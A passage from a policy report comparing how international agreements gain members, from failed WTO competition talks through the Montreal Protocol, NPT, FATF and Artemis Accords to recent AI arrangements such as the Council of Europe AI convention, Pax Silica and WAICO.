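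Bradford (2010) uses the same reasoning in *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails* to explain why intellectual property was different. Drug and software companies knew they would profit from stronger patents and copyright, and lobbied hard. The major economies agreed with one another and knew which countries they had to compensate. Competition rules had almost no such support from business. The International Chamber of Commerce, which endorsed the CAP in 2019, had said in 2000 that the WTO should not develop competition laws at that time.

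*Competition Law and the WTO* (2007) puts more weight on the content of the rules. It argues that the WTO needed competition law designed for it that both rich and poor members could support over the long term, and that nobody had developed this.

The record of the talks supports Bradford on uncertainty. According to the WTO's *Report (2002) of the Working Group* (2002), some members wanted a realistic estimate of costs before ministers decided how to negotiate, but this was impossible until they knew what the obligations would be. The record also gives some support to Guzman. Pakistan's ambassador said in 2001 that his government could be flexible on competition if its partners responded to Pakistan's own priorities. But neither theory fully explains why countries rejected an agreement they would have been free to ignore, and their distrust of the claim that it would be optional seems more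 important.

The balance of the proposed obligations probably mattered as well. The Doha text referred to "core principles" for national competition regimes but only to "voluntary cooperation" between agencies. Jenny reported doubts that rich countries would help poorer ones against international cartels without a duty to do so, and some governments wanted the rules to cover cartels that a country tolerates because they only harm foreigners. In the WTO's *Study on Issues Relating to a Possible Multilateral Framework on Competition Policy* (2003), Simon Evenett estimated that international cartels overcharged developing countries by billions of dollars a year. The proposal was therefore firmer about the legal changes it asked of developing countries than about the cooperation they stood to gain from, which helps explain how countries that had wanted binding rules in the 1980s could oppose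 them in 2003.

### Similar principles without the binding force

The core principles in the Doha text were transparency, non-discrimination and procedural fairness. The CAP covers much the same principles. India and Kenya were among the leading opponents of WTO negotiations, but both countries' agencies later joined the CAP.

The WTO version would have been fairly shallow. Its supporters suggested that governments could bring disputes only over whether another country had certain basic procedures, not over whether an agency had followed them in a particular case. Members still worried about the burden. In countries where court rulings set precedents, for instance, a duty to report important decisions might have covered nearly every published judgment, including those in private lawsuits.

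The comparison gives some support to the view that governments will accept a principle as long as it does not bind them, but much else had changed by 2019. India's competition agency did not start enforcing its present law until 2009, so a promise about procedure would have meant more new work in 2003 than in 2019. The WTO proposal also included rules on cartels and was part of a larger dispute over investment and farming. Trade ministers had to weigh competition rules against everything else they wanted from the talks, while the head of an agency could sign the CAP without giving up anything in another field.

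### Six agencies and a model agreement

Delrahim signed another agreement in 2020, the year after the CAP opened. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Multilateral Mutual Assistance and Cooperation Framework for Competition Authorities* brings together both U.S. competition agencies and those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

It consists of a non-binding memorandum and an attached model for binding agreements that any two or more of the agencies could negotiate later. In the memorandum, the agencies say they intend to exchange experience, lend each other staff, coordinate investigations and share whatever information their laws already let them share. An agency can leave at any time, though the others expect 60 days' notice.

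The model goes much further than the memorandum. Suppose Canada's agency suspects a cartel, and an important witness and some documents are in New Zealand. Under the memorandum, New Zealand's agency could arrange an interview if the witness was willing. Under an agreement based on the model, the agency could compel the witness to testify, search offices and send the evidence to Canada. Canadian officials could also question the witness themselves, if New Zealand's law allowed it. New Zealand would normally have to help even if the suspected conduct was legal there.

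Several safeguards make this easier to accept. An agency can refuse a request if it lacks the resources or if helping would harm its country's "important interests", but it must consult the other agency first and explain any refusal. The agency that receives evidence may use it only for the investigation it named, unless the other agency consents to another use. If it misuses or leaks the evidence, the other agency can end the agreement at once, and the duty to protect the evidence continues afterwards.

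Neither layer has an accession clause. The participants are the six agencies that signed, and any change to the memorandum needs the consensus of all of them, so a single agency could keep a newcomer out. The founders seem to have expected others to copy their text rather than join them. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General Makan Delrahim Signs Antitrust Cooperation Framework*, Delrahim hoped that the framework would "provide a model for agencies around the world".

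The small membership reflects legal limits as well as caution. The memorandum notes that all the participants' countries have laws that let them share confidential information in some circumstances, and all treat some cartels as crimes. It adds that sharing depends on trust, which agencies build through informal cooperation. An agency head can sign the CAP alone, but cannot promise to hand over compelled testimony unless the legislature has allowed it. The FTC explains that the American agencies get this power from a 1994 law. When they signed the framework in 2020, the Justice Department's announcement mentioned one agreement under that law, made with Australia in 1999.

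Even these six agencies were careful about how much they promised. The announcement said they would use "best efforts" to negotiate agreements based on the model, but the memorandum says only that they "may refer to" it. The announcement also excludes cases under the main American law on notifying mergers, so the files companies submit for merger review would stay outside the arrangement. The participants planned to review the framework every five years, with the first review due in 2025.

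### Where deeper cooperation has grown

The Nordic countries have gone further than the six agencies' memorandum. Denmark, Iceland and Norway concluded an agreement on competition cases in 2001, and Sweden joined in 2003. A new agreement in 2017 included Finland and let the agencies request information and carry out inspections for one another. These countries have similar legal systems and have long cooperated. Denmark, Finland and Sweden could already exchange evidence as EU members, so the agreement mattered most for their dealings with Iceland and Norway. The group took 16 years to grow from three members to five, even though all five were obvious candidates from the start.

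The European Union is the largest example of deep cooperation on competition. Its Commission can inspect companies' premises and fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover. Governments were slow to give up this control. Lucey (2021), in *In the absence of global antitrust law*, recounts that the original six members struggled to agree on how to enforce the rules, and that members discussed a common system for mergers for decades before adopting one in the late 1980s. New members accept the rules and the Commission's powers because membership gives them access to the EU's market and a vote on its laws. This is much like the exchange Guzman hoped for at the WTO, except that the EU can refuse membership to a country that does not accept the competition rules.

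Britain lost its place in that system when it left the EU. The two have since negotiated a separate agreement on competition cases, which Mondaq's *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement* describes as a significant step but limited in scope. The agreement does not make cooperation automatic or restore joint investigations. It also generally forbids either side to pass the other's information to a third country without written approval, so Britain's agency generally needs that approval before it can share European evidence with its five partners in the 2020 framework. Each new confidential arrangement needs its own permissions, and a country that belongs to two groups cannot automatically pass information between them.

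### How competition law spread without a treaty

While the negotiations on binding rules were failing, competition law spread to most of the world. *Competition Policy and the Multilateral Trading System* (Anderson 2019), a talk by a former WTO official, puts the number of competition regimes at 50 to 60 when the WTO began its work. Rill and Seidl give a figure of about 20 for a few years earlier. The counts depend on what qualifies as a regime, but by either count, most countries that have a competition law today adopted it without any worldwide duty to do so.

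Many of them had their own reasons. Lucey cites an earlier explanation by Merit Janow and James Rill that formerly communist countries needed rules for their new markets, cross-border mergers became more common, and governments grew more worried about international cartels. As tariffs fell, governments also noticed that agreements between companies could keep imports out just as effectively.

Outside pressure and help mattered too. Countries that wanted to join the EU had to adopt its competition rules, and many trade agreements contain chapters on competition. A government writing its first law could copy much of it from the EU or another established system. The WTO says its staff kept offering technical help after the working group stopped meeting, including to countries applying for membership. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, runs voluntary reviews in which officials from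 other countries examine a government's competition policy.

A competition law does not ensure that an agency cooperates with others. In 2020 UN members adopted guidance on how competition agencies can work together on cases. UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the guiding policies and procedures* (2026) notes that some agencies in developing countries are still unfamiliar with using it. In November 2025 UNCTAD asked agencies for their contact details and current laws, and 27 replied. To show how the guidance works, UNCTAD staff had officials imagine how cooperation might have gone in a cartel case from Mauritius if they had applied it.

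The CAP mainly recorded a convergence that had already happened. More than 130 competition law regimes existed by the time it opened, so it cannot have caused the spread of competition law. It also did little to make their procedures alike, judging by how few changes its own report attributed to it.

There is a stronger case that the ICN as a whole has had some influence. Dozens of young agencies have been able to use its recommendations and training materials. Lucey thinks it has built shared habits and trust among competition officials, and that it aims to make national systems more standard but not identical. She bases this on published material and her own experience as an adviser to the network, so it is informed testimony rather than a measurement of the ICN's effect. That effect would be hard to measure because very few agencies are outside the network to serve as a comparison, and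 many members were also following EU rules, carrying out trade agreements or receiving technical help during the same years.

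## Which other agreements grew from a few founders, and why?

Governments never agreed on binding global competition rules, but they have agreed on binding rules in other fields, sometimes starting with a small group. Five agreements are useful to compare because each attracted later members in a different way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) opens public contracts to foreign companies, and the Artemis Accords set out principles for exploring the Moon.

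### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics plants, damage it equally wherever they escape. Protecting the ozone layer is therefore a public good, and in the ten-state example an agreement to provide a public good stays small.

The Montreal Protocol had about 30 parties, rather than a few, when it took effect in January 1989. Its minimum participation clause required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives 163 parties eight years later, and the WTO dates universal ratification to 2009. The obligations also grew. The founders first agreed to halve their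 production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998, but by 1992 the members had agreed that developed countries would end nearly all production and consumption of them by the end of 1995.

Treaties often include rules on how members deal with non-members. The *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) lists two common types, which require members either to encourage non-members to join or to restrict trade with those that do not meet the treaty's requirements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them by 1993. The restrictions then extended to refrigerators, aerosols and other goods containing CFCs. Members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered most electronics. A country that met the limits without joining could get an exemption,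 so the restrictions penalized non-compliance rather than non-membership.

South Korea is the best evidence that these rules worked. Its factories supplied 36% of the CFCs and similar chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching away from these chemicals to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992. A year later, the members decided not to restrict goods made with CFCs, because inspectors often could not detect that a factory had used them. The penalty that most threatened Korean electronics never took effect, but the government could not have counted on that when it joined.

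Trade rules were not enough to persuade most poorer countries to join. The original text contained these rules, along with a ten-year grace period for developing countries that used little of the chemicals, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people, said they would join only if they received adequate money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the fund, and a vote needed a two-thirds majority in each group.

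Membership then rose quickly. The OECD paper argues that the fund brought in India and China, and that the trade limits then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country, because those outside had so few countries left to trade with. The ten-state example has the same kind of tipping point.

Substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheap, but this rival explanation does little to explain why the founders agreed to the first cuts, because few people knew it in 1987. American industries uniformly argued then that no affordable alternatives existed. A year earlier DuPont, the largest American producer, had said only that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. Cheap substitutes probably explain much of what followed, since members could tighten the limits as the cost of meeting them fell, and joining became less daunting each year.

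According to the OECD paper, nobody can separate the effects of the trade limits, the money and the other inducements. Korea had at least five other reasons to join, including public concern about the ozone layer and help with new technology. The evidence is mainly the order of events and commentators' interpretations of it. This is decent evidence that trade limits alone were not enough, but weaker evidence that they were necessary.

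Joining also required little at first. Developing countries did not have to freeze their CFC use until 1999, and between 1986 and 1994 consumption of the main controlled chemicals rose by 95% in China and 193% in India. Later amendments, which added new chemicals, bound only the members that ratified them. In 1997, 116 of the protocol's 163 parties had ratified the first major amendment and only 72 the second. Members could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list much faster, because those changes bound everyone after six months. Compliance has not been perfect. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman point to a recent rise in Chinese emissions of CFC-11, one of the original five CFCs.

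### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has two permanent classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the IAEA. In return, the treaty recognizes a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

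The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. It had about 110 parties ten years later and has about 190 now. France and China could have joined at any time and kept their weapons, but they waited until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, because they had no realistic prospect of building them. In return they got a similar promise from their neighbors, and this benefit grew as more neighbors joined. States under American protection, such as West Germany and Japan, had another reason to do without their own weapons. A few countries gave up far more. South Africa dismantled six bombs around the time it joined in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet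 weapons on their territory to Russia. But apartheid was ending and the Soviet Union had just collapsed, so those governments had reasons to disarm that had little to do with the treaty's terms.

Finke attributes members' acceptance of unprecedented inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war would be an unacceptable danger. He cites President Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Kennedy's estimate helps explain why the United States wanted the treaty, but it explains less about why Mexico or Sweden accepted inspectors, since the treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit any.

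Civilian nuclear technology was a weaker inducement to join than it looks, because non-members could get it too. The treaty lets members sell nuclear material to a non-member if inspectors can monitor that material. The main exporting countries did not agree until 1992 to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. In 2008 they exempted India from this rule, largely because the United States urged them to. India gained much of the nuclear trade open to members while keeping its weapons and staying out of the treaty. Founders who offer a benefit to members will likewise be tempted to extend it to any holdout that is a valuable customer or ally.

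Withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also caused problems. A member may leave by giving three months' notice and describing the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. Finke notes that the United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still does not admit inspectors.

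The division into two classes has remained a grievance. In 2017, 122 states, nearly all of them NPT members, adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. The NPT became almost universal despite its unequal terms, but many of its members regard the disarmament promise as unfulfilled.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries created FATF at their Paris summit in 1989, when drug traffickers were moving their profits through banks in countries that often had no law against it. FATF's own history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), names 16 original members: the seven countries, the European Commission, and eight other states including Switzerland and Luxembourg. Within a year the members agreed on 40 recommendations for laws, banking rules and policing. In 1991 they began checking members' progress, first through self-assessments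 and later through visits by officials from other members.

FATF is not based on a treaty. Its mandate was non-binding and temporary for three decades, and *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* lists five successive terms. Ministers made the mandate permanent in 2019.

FATF had 28 members after ten years and has 40 now, including two regional organizations. FATF's official member list, *Find out about the world, a region, or a country*, includes China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. By 2019, 205 countries and territories belonged either to FATF or to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standards, and most of them were not among the members that wrote those standards.

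Outsiders comply largely because FATF keeps two public lists. The grey list names places that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan for fixing them. The blacklist currently names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against the first two. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that a grey listing does not by itself oblige American banks to apply stricter checks to every customer linked to the country. But banks must consider the listing when they judge risk, and a cautious bank may well ask for more documents or turn some business away.

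This penalty is easier to sustain than a tariff or an export ban. Thousands of banks make being listed more damaging by acting to protect themselves, so members do not have to give up revenue or agree on a punishment. The penalty works only because the founders included the countries with the largest financial centers, which almost every other country needs to use.

Russia's history shows both the strength of the lists and their limits. It was on an early blacklist, left it in 2002 after reforming its laws, and became a full member in June 2003. FATF suspended it on 24 February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. A year later, FATF (2024) warned of Russia's growing financial ties with countries subject to countermeasures. Yet Interfax (2025) reported that Russia was still on neither list. FATF decides by consensus, so it can probably list a small country like Monaco more easily than a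 large one with allies among the members.

Countries do act to get off FATF's lists, but it is less clear whether the lists change how they deal with dirty money or only what their laws say. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the grey list on 30 October 2026, after completing their plans and receiving visits from assessors. However, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low rating for effectiveness. FATF rates whether a system works in practice separately from whether the right laws exist.

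That figure suggests that outside pressure can produce a law much faster than it can produce a capable police unit. A government that mainly wants to satisfy foreign banks also has little reason to go beyond what assessors check. But the figure does not prove that the laws are useless, because it covers only the poorest countries, which have few trained investigators, and nobody knows how they would have done without FATF.

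### The Government Procurement Agreement

Governments prefer to buy from domestic companies. Under the GPA, each member lists the ministries, agencies and kinds of contract that it will open to other members' companies. Those companies may bid on equal terms for listed contracts above a certain value and can challenge unfair decisions.

The present agreement grew out of a 1979 code and took effect in 1996 with seven parties: Canada, the European Community, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. It had 13 parties ten years later and 22 after North Macedonia joined in 2023. Because the European Union counts as one party, those 22 cover 49 of the WTO's 166 members.

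After 30 years, more than two-thirds of WTO members are still outside the GPA, even though its incentives should make it grow by itself. Only members get the right to bid, and each new member adds a market. Some members also penalize outsiders. American federal agencies, for example, generally may not buy goods from countries outside the GPA for contracts the agreement covers, although the law exempts the poorest countries and those with certain other trade agreements.

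One reason is the terms of entry. Any WTO member may apply, but it has to agree on terms with all the existing parties. They ask the applicant to open the contracts of more ministries and regional governments, and to lower the contract values at which the agreement applies, until they are satisfied. China applied in December 2007 and improved its offer several times, but by 2025 it still had not joined. The existing parties wanted it to open more of the contracts of its provinces and state-owned companies. Each party can hold out for a better deal, and its companies lose little while it waits.

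A second reason is that the benefit varies widely between countries. Countries with large engineering firms can win contracts abroad, but those without them would open their own contracts to foreign companies and get little in return. Brazil applied in 2020 but withdrew its application in 2023 under a new government, which wanted to use public purchases to support Brazilian industry. India has never applied. A country that wants access to one large market can often get it through a bilateral trade deal.

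Some smaller members, such as Armenia, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine, promised to seek GPA membership when they negotiated their entry to the WTO. They faced the sort of pressure that Vanuatu resisted over civil aircraft, so some GPA accessions are poor evidence of the agreement's own appeal.

### Two agreements about the Moon

The United States drafted the Artemis Accords to guide countries that join its program to return astronauts to the Moon. Eight countries signed on 13 October 2020. According to *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026), the other founders were Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The principles include peaceful use, transparency, emergency help for astronauts and publication of scientific data. The Accords are not legally binding, and much of the text repeats the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which most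 signatories had already joined.

The Artemis Accords are gaining signatories faster than before. It took 63 months for the first 52 countries to join the founders, ending with Portugal, the 60th signatory, in January 2026. Another 18 joined in under ten months. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino raised the total to 76 in September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

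Few of the countries that signed the Artemis Accords will send anyone to the Moon. As *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) explains, a signatory need not take part in the Artemis program or have a space program. The US State Department welcomed Portugal's signature as an extension of a close partnership with a NATO ally, and many other signatories also strengthen their ties with the United States by joining. A government gives up almost nothing by signing, and it gets a ceremony, goodwill in Washington and perhaps a better chance of work for its scientists.

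Vietnam signed the Artemis Accords on 28 October 2026. Two days later, FATF expressed significant concern about the country's slow progress against money laundering and told it to show tangible improvement by February. A government can endorse principles about the Moon quickly, but supervising banks takes years of work by people who may not want to do it.

China and Russia have not signed, and have announced plans for their own lunar base. Apart from the United States, China is the only country with a serious program to land people on the Moon in the next few years, so the 78 signatories do not include the country whose conduct there matters second most.

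An earlier agreement on the same subject gained few members. The UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, and any state could join. Under it, the Moon's natural resources are the common heritage of mankind, and members must set up an international system to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. Such a system could have obliged the countries and companies that paid for a mine to share the proceeds. The agreement took effect in 1984 with five parties: Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay. It had nine parties ten years later and 17 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

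The Moon Agreement contained a substantial promise, but the states able to mine the Moon had nothing to gain from making it. No trade rule or fund gave them a reason to join, and the members had nothing they could withhold from them. Saudi Arabia, the first country to leave the agreement, gave notice of its withdrawal six months after it signed the Artemis Accords in 2022.

The table sets the Moon Agreement beside the five cases. It counts the European Union as one party to the GPA.

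| Agreement | Founders | Main obligation | Inducement | At the start | After ten years | Latest | Important holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Mostly industrialized countries | Phase out ozone-depleting chemicals | Trade limits, fund, grace period | About 30 (1989) | 163 (1997, after eight years) | Universal | None |
| NPT | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | No new nuclear weapons; inspections | Security, civilian technology | 43 needed (1970) | About 110 | About 190 | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea left |
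| FATF | G7, European Commission, eight others | Laws and policing against money laundering | Lists that make banks wary | 16 (1989) | 28 | 40, with Russia suspended | Iran, Myanmar and North Korea reject or fail the standards |
| GPA | Seven, mostly rich parties | Let members' companies bid for public contracts | Access to members' contracts | 7 (1996) | 13 | 22 (2023) | China, India, Brazil |
| Artemis Accords | United States and seven partners | Non-binding principles for space | Ties with the United States | 8 (2020) | Not until 2030 | 78 (October 2026) | China, Russia |
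| Moon Agreement | First five parties, none a major space power | Share control of lunar resources | None for states able to reach the Moon | 5 (1984) | 9 | 17 (2024) | All the leading space powers |

### The selection problem

There is usually little research on agreements that failed to grow, which makes the successes hard to interpret. Suppose that small groups of countries had started 50 agreements, 20 of which limited trade with outsiders. Four of those 20 attracted most of the world, as did six of the 30 without trade limits, so the success rate was 20% either way. But someone who studied only the four successes with trade limits would find governments that worried about losing trade, and might conclude that trade limits bring countries in.

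Nobody has a complete list of the failures. Lists of treaties in force leave out those that never took effect, such as the Havana Charter and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. A group of mostly rich countries negotiated the latter between 2008 and 2010 and hoped that others would join. It needed six ratifications, but the European Parliament rejected it in 2012, and only Japan ever ratified it. Ideas that governments abandoned before writing a text, like most of the competition proposals of the 1990s, are even harder to trace.

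Negotiators also choose inducements to fit the problem. They wrote trade limits into the Montreal Protocol when a few industrialized countries made most of the CFCs and bought most of the goods that depended on them. Had the negotiators expected the limits to fail, they might have left them out. A simple comparison of treaties with and without trade limits would then make the limits look more effective than they would be elsewhere. The Moon Agreement is only one stalled agreement and cannot correct for these problems, but it shows that an open invitation and a good cause are not enough to make an agreement grow.

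### What the broad and deep agreements had in common

Of the five, only the Montreal Protocol was clearly both broad and deep. The NPT and FATF come close. The NPT required a lot from the few members that could have built weapons and little from the rest. FATF requires a lot from everyone, but in many poor countries much of the change is only on paper.

In all three, the founders already controlled most of something that other countries could not easily do without. For the Montreal Protocol this was the market for refrigerators and electronics, and for FATF it was the banking system. The NPT's founders could offer or withhold protection as well as nuclear supplies. The GPA's members also control something valuable, but a country can do without the right to bid for Canadian road contracts. An outsider's need for what the founders have seems to matter more than whether the benefit is exclusive.

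These agreements also made joining easier for countries that would find it hard, in very different ways. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years and help with the costs, but they had to reach the same end point. That worked better than the NPT's permanent classes of members, which still cause resentment after more than 50 years. FATF applies one set of standards to everyone and has only recently agreed to give the poorest countries more support, after finding how badly those countries were doing.

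Outsiders could check at least part of what a member did. The IAEA sends inspectors, and FATF sends assessors, who have recently examined the United States as well as Mexico. The Montreal Protocol relied more on countries' own figures, and by August 1997 only 113 of 161 had reported their data for 1995. These gaps were tolerable because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. The Artemis Accords have no comparable system, but there is little need for one while most signatories have nothing on the Moon to inspect.

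The rules grew stricter after many countries had joined. The Montreal Protocol's members went from halving a few chemicals to eliminating dozens. FATF extended its rules to terrorist financing in 2001 and weapons proliferation in 2012, and the IAEA gained wider inspection powers after it missed Iraq's secret weapons program. But all three imposed real obligations from the start. A 50% cut in CFCs was a serious commitment in 1987, when industry insisted that it had no substitutes, and countries that renounced nuclear weapons in 1970 did so completely. The record favors starting with a real obligation that members can later tighten over starting with a symbolic one.

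Even agreements like these can fail to attract states that see the banned technology as vital to their security. India, Pakistan and Israel saw nuclear weapons that way, and neither the offer of civilian nuclear technology nor decades of pressure persuaded them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Montreal Protocol didn't have this problem because no government thought its survival depended on CFCs.

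## Are states joining the AI arrangements that are already open?

Since 2024, governments have opened several AI arrangements to new members, and many states have joined. They have joined fastest where signing brings investment, training or goodwill and requires little of them, as happened with the Artemis Accords on space exploration. None of the AI arrangements yet obliges a member to test, inspect or limit the companies that build frontier AI.

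### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Unlike most AI arrangements, it is legally binding. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

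On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 20 countries and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. Ten of the 21 signed on the first day, and the rest signed over the next 21 months, ending with Albania in June 2026. Even if four more had ratified on 24 October, the waiting period would have kept the convention from entering into force until February 2027.

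The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not itself a member. Its 27 countries are members, but the EU is acting for them and none has signed separately. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Ratification by Andorra, Iceland, San Marino and any one other signatory would be enough. The requirement is easy to meet, but the signatories have little reason to hurry because ratifying brings no market access, money or chips.

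The Council of Europe explains that parties to its convention must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and that anyone whose rights a system significantly affects can complain. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules directly or take other measures to the same end. Norway chose to apply the rules, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU, the only party to ratify so far, declared that it would apply the rules through its AI Act. It had adopted that act before the convention opened, so it has mostly promised to enforce a law it already had.

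Little of this affects frontier developers. The convention does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So a company could probably finish the largest training run yet before the convention applied to the model. The EU's AI Act does put duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but those duties do not depend on the convention.

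Eleven governments from outside the Council of Europe helped draft the convention, and five of them have signed it: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed under President Biden and has not ratified. Countries that had no part in the drafting, such as China and India, cannot join yet. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite them only if every party agrees.

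### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. Eight countries attended its first summit in Washington in December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, six of them signed its declaration: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, names the same founders except Britain. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, but both had joined by June 2026, when The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members. The list also included Germany, India, Kazakhstan and the EU. Argentina, Australia and Costa Rica were on it, although none has signed the Council of Europe convention they helped draft.

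A government joins by signing a non-binding declaration. In return, its companies can take part in shared investments in AI projects, and a planned scheme, Pax Pass, would speed members' AI-related goods through Panama. Kazakhstan's government said membership could support investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The United States wants members to move toward joint export controls, so membership may become more demanding later.

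At their June summit, the members and some other governments, 35 in all, signed a looser statement on AI opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

Ten members signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews. Those four would bring the total to 14, or two-thirds of the June membership.

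The declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to AI as "super intelligence". The US government now uses this term for AI in general, not only for systems much smarter than people. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies, such as chips and the machines that make them, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and power supplies. VOA reports that they also intend to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. They plan five working groups, on innovation-friendly policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure supply hubs, and security and resilience.

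None of the five groups has the job of testing models before release or limiting training. The security group might eventually deal with the theft of model weights, which would help keep dangerous models away from criminals but would not check whether developers should have built them.

Every chip-producing state in Belfield's plan except Taiwan is on The National's list of Pax Silica members, so the group could make chip sales depend on safety rules, as he proposed. So far, its members have agreed only to protect the supply chain from rivals.

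### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and held the signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among the first signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at a meeting in Beijing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

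By 12 August, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign minister. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an Italian newspaper article on China's ratification in November, gives the same number. WAICO may therefore be following the same pattern as the CAP, which nearly all participants joined within four months, but it is too early to be sure.

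Signing is only the first step here as well. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so, and Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two.

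Any state may join WAICO, and each member has one vote on its council. Sytnik's column in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), explains that the council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no binding arbitration. A country that joins in 2030 would have the same vote as China, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would give two founders a permanent veto.

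China would still have more influence than its single vote gives it. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and Sytnik points out that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The agreement also lets the organization accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, without capping any donor's share or requiring a public register. If China paid for most of the work, it could largely choose which projects went ahead.

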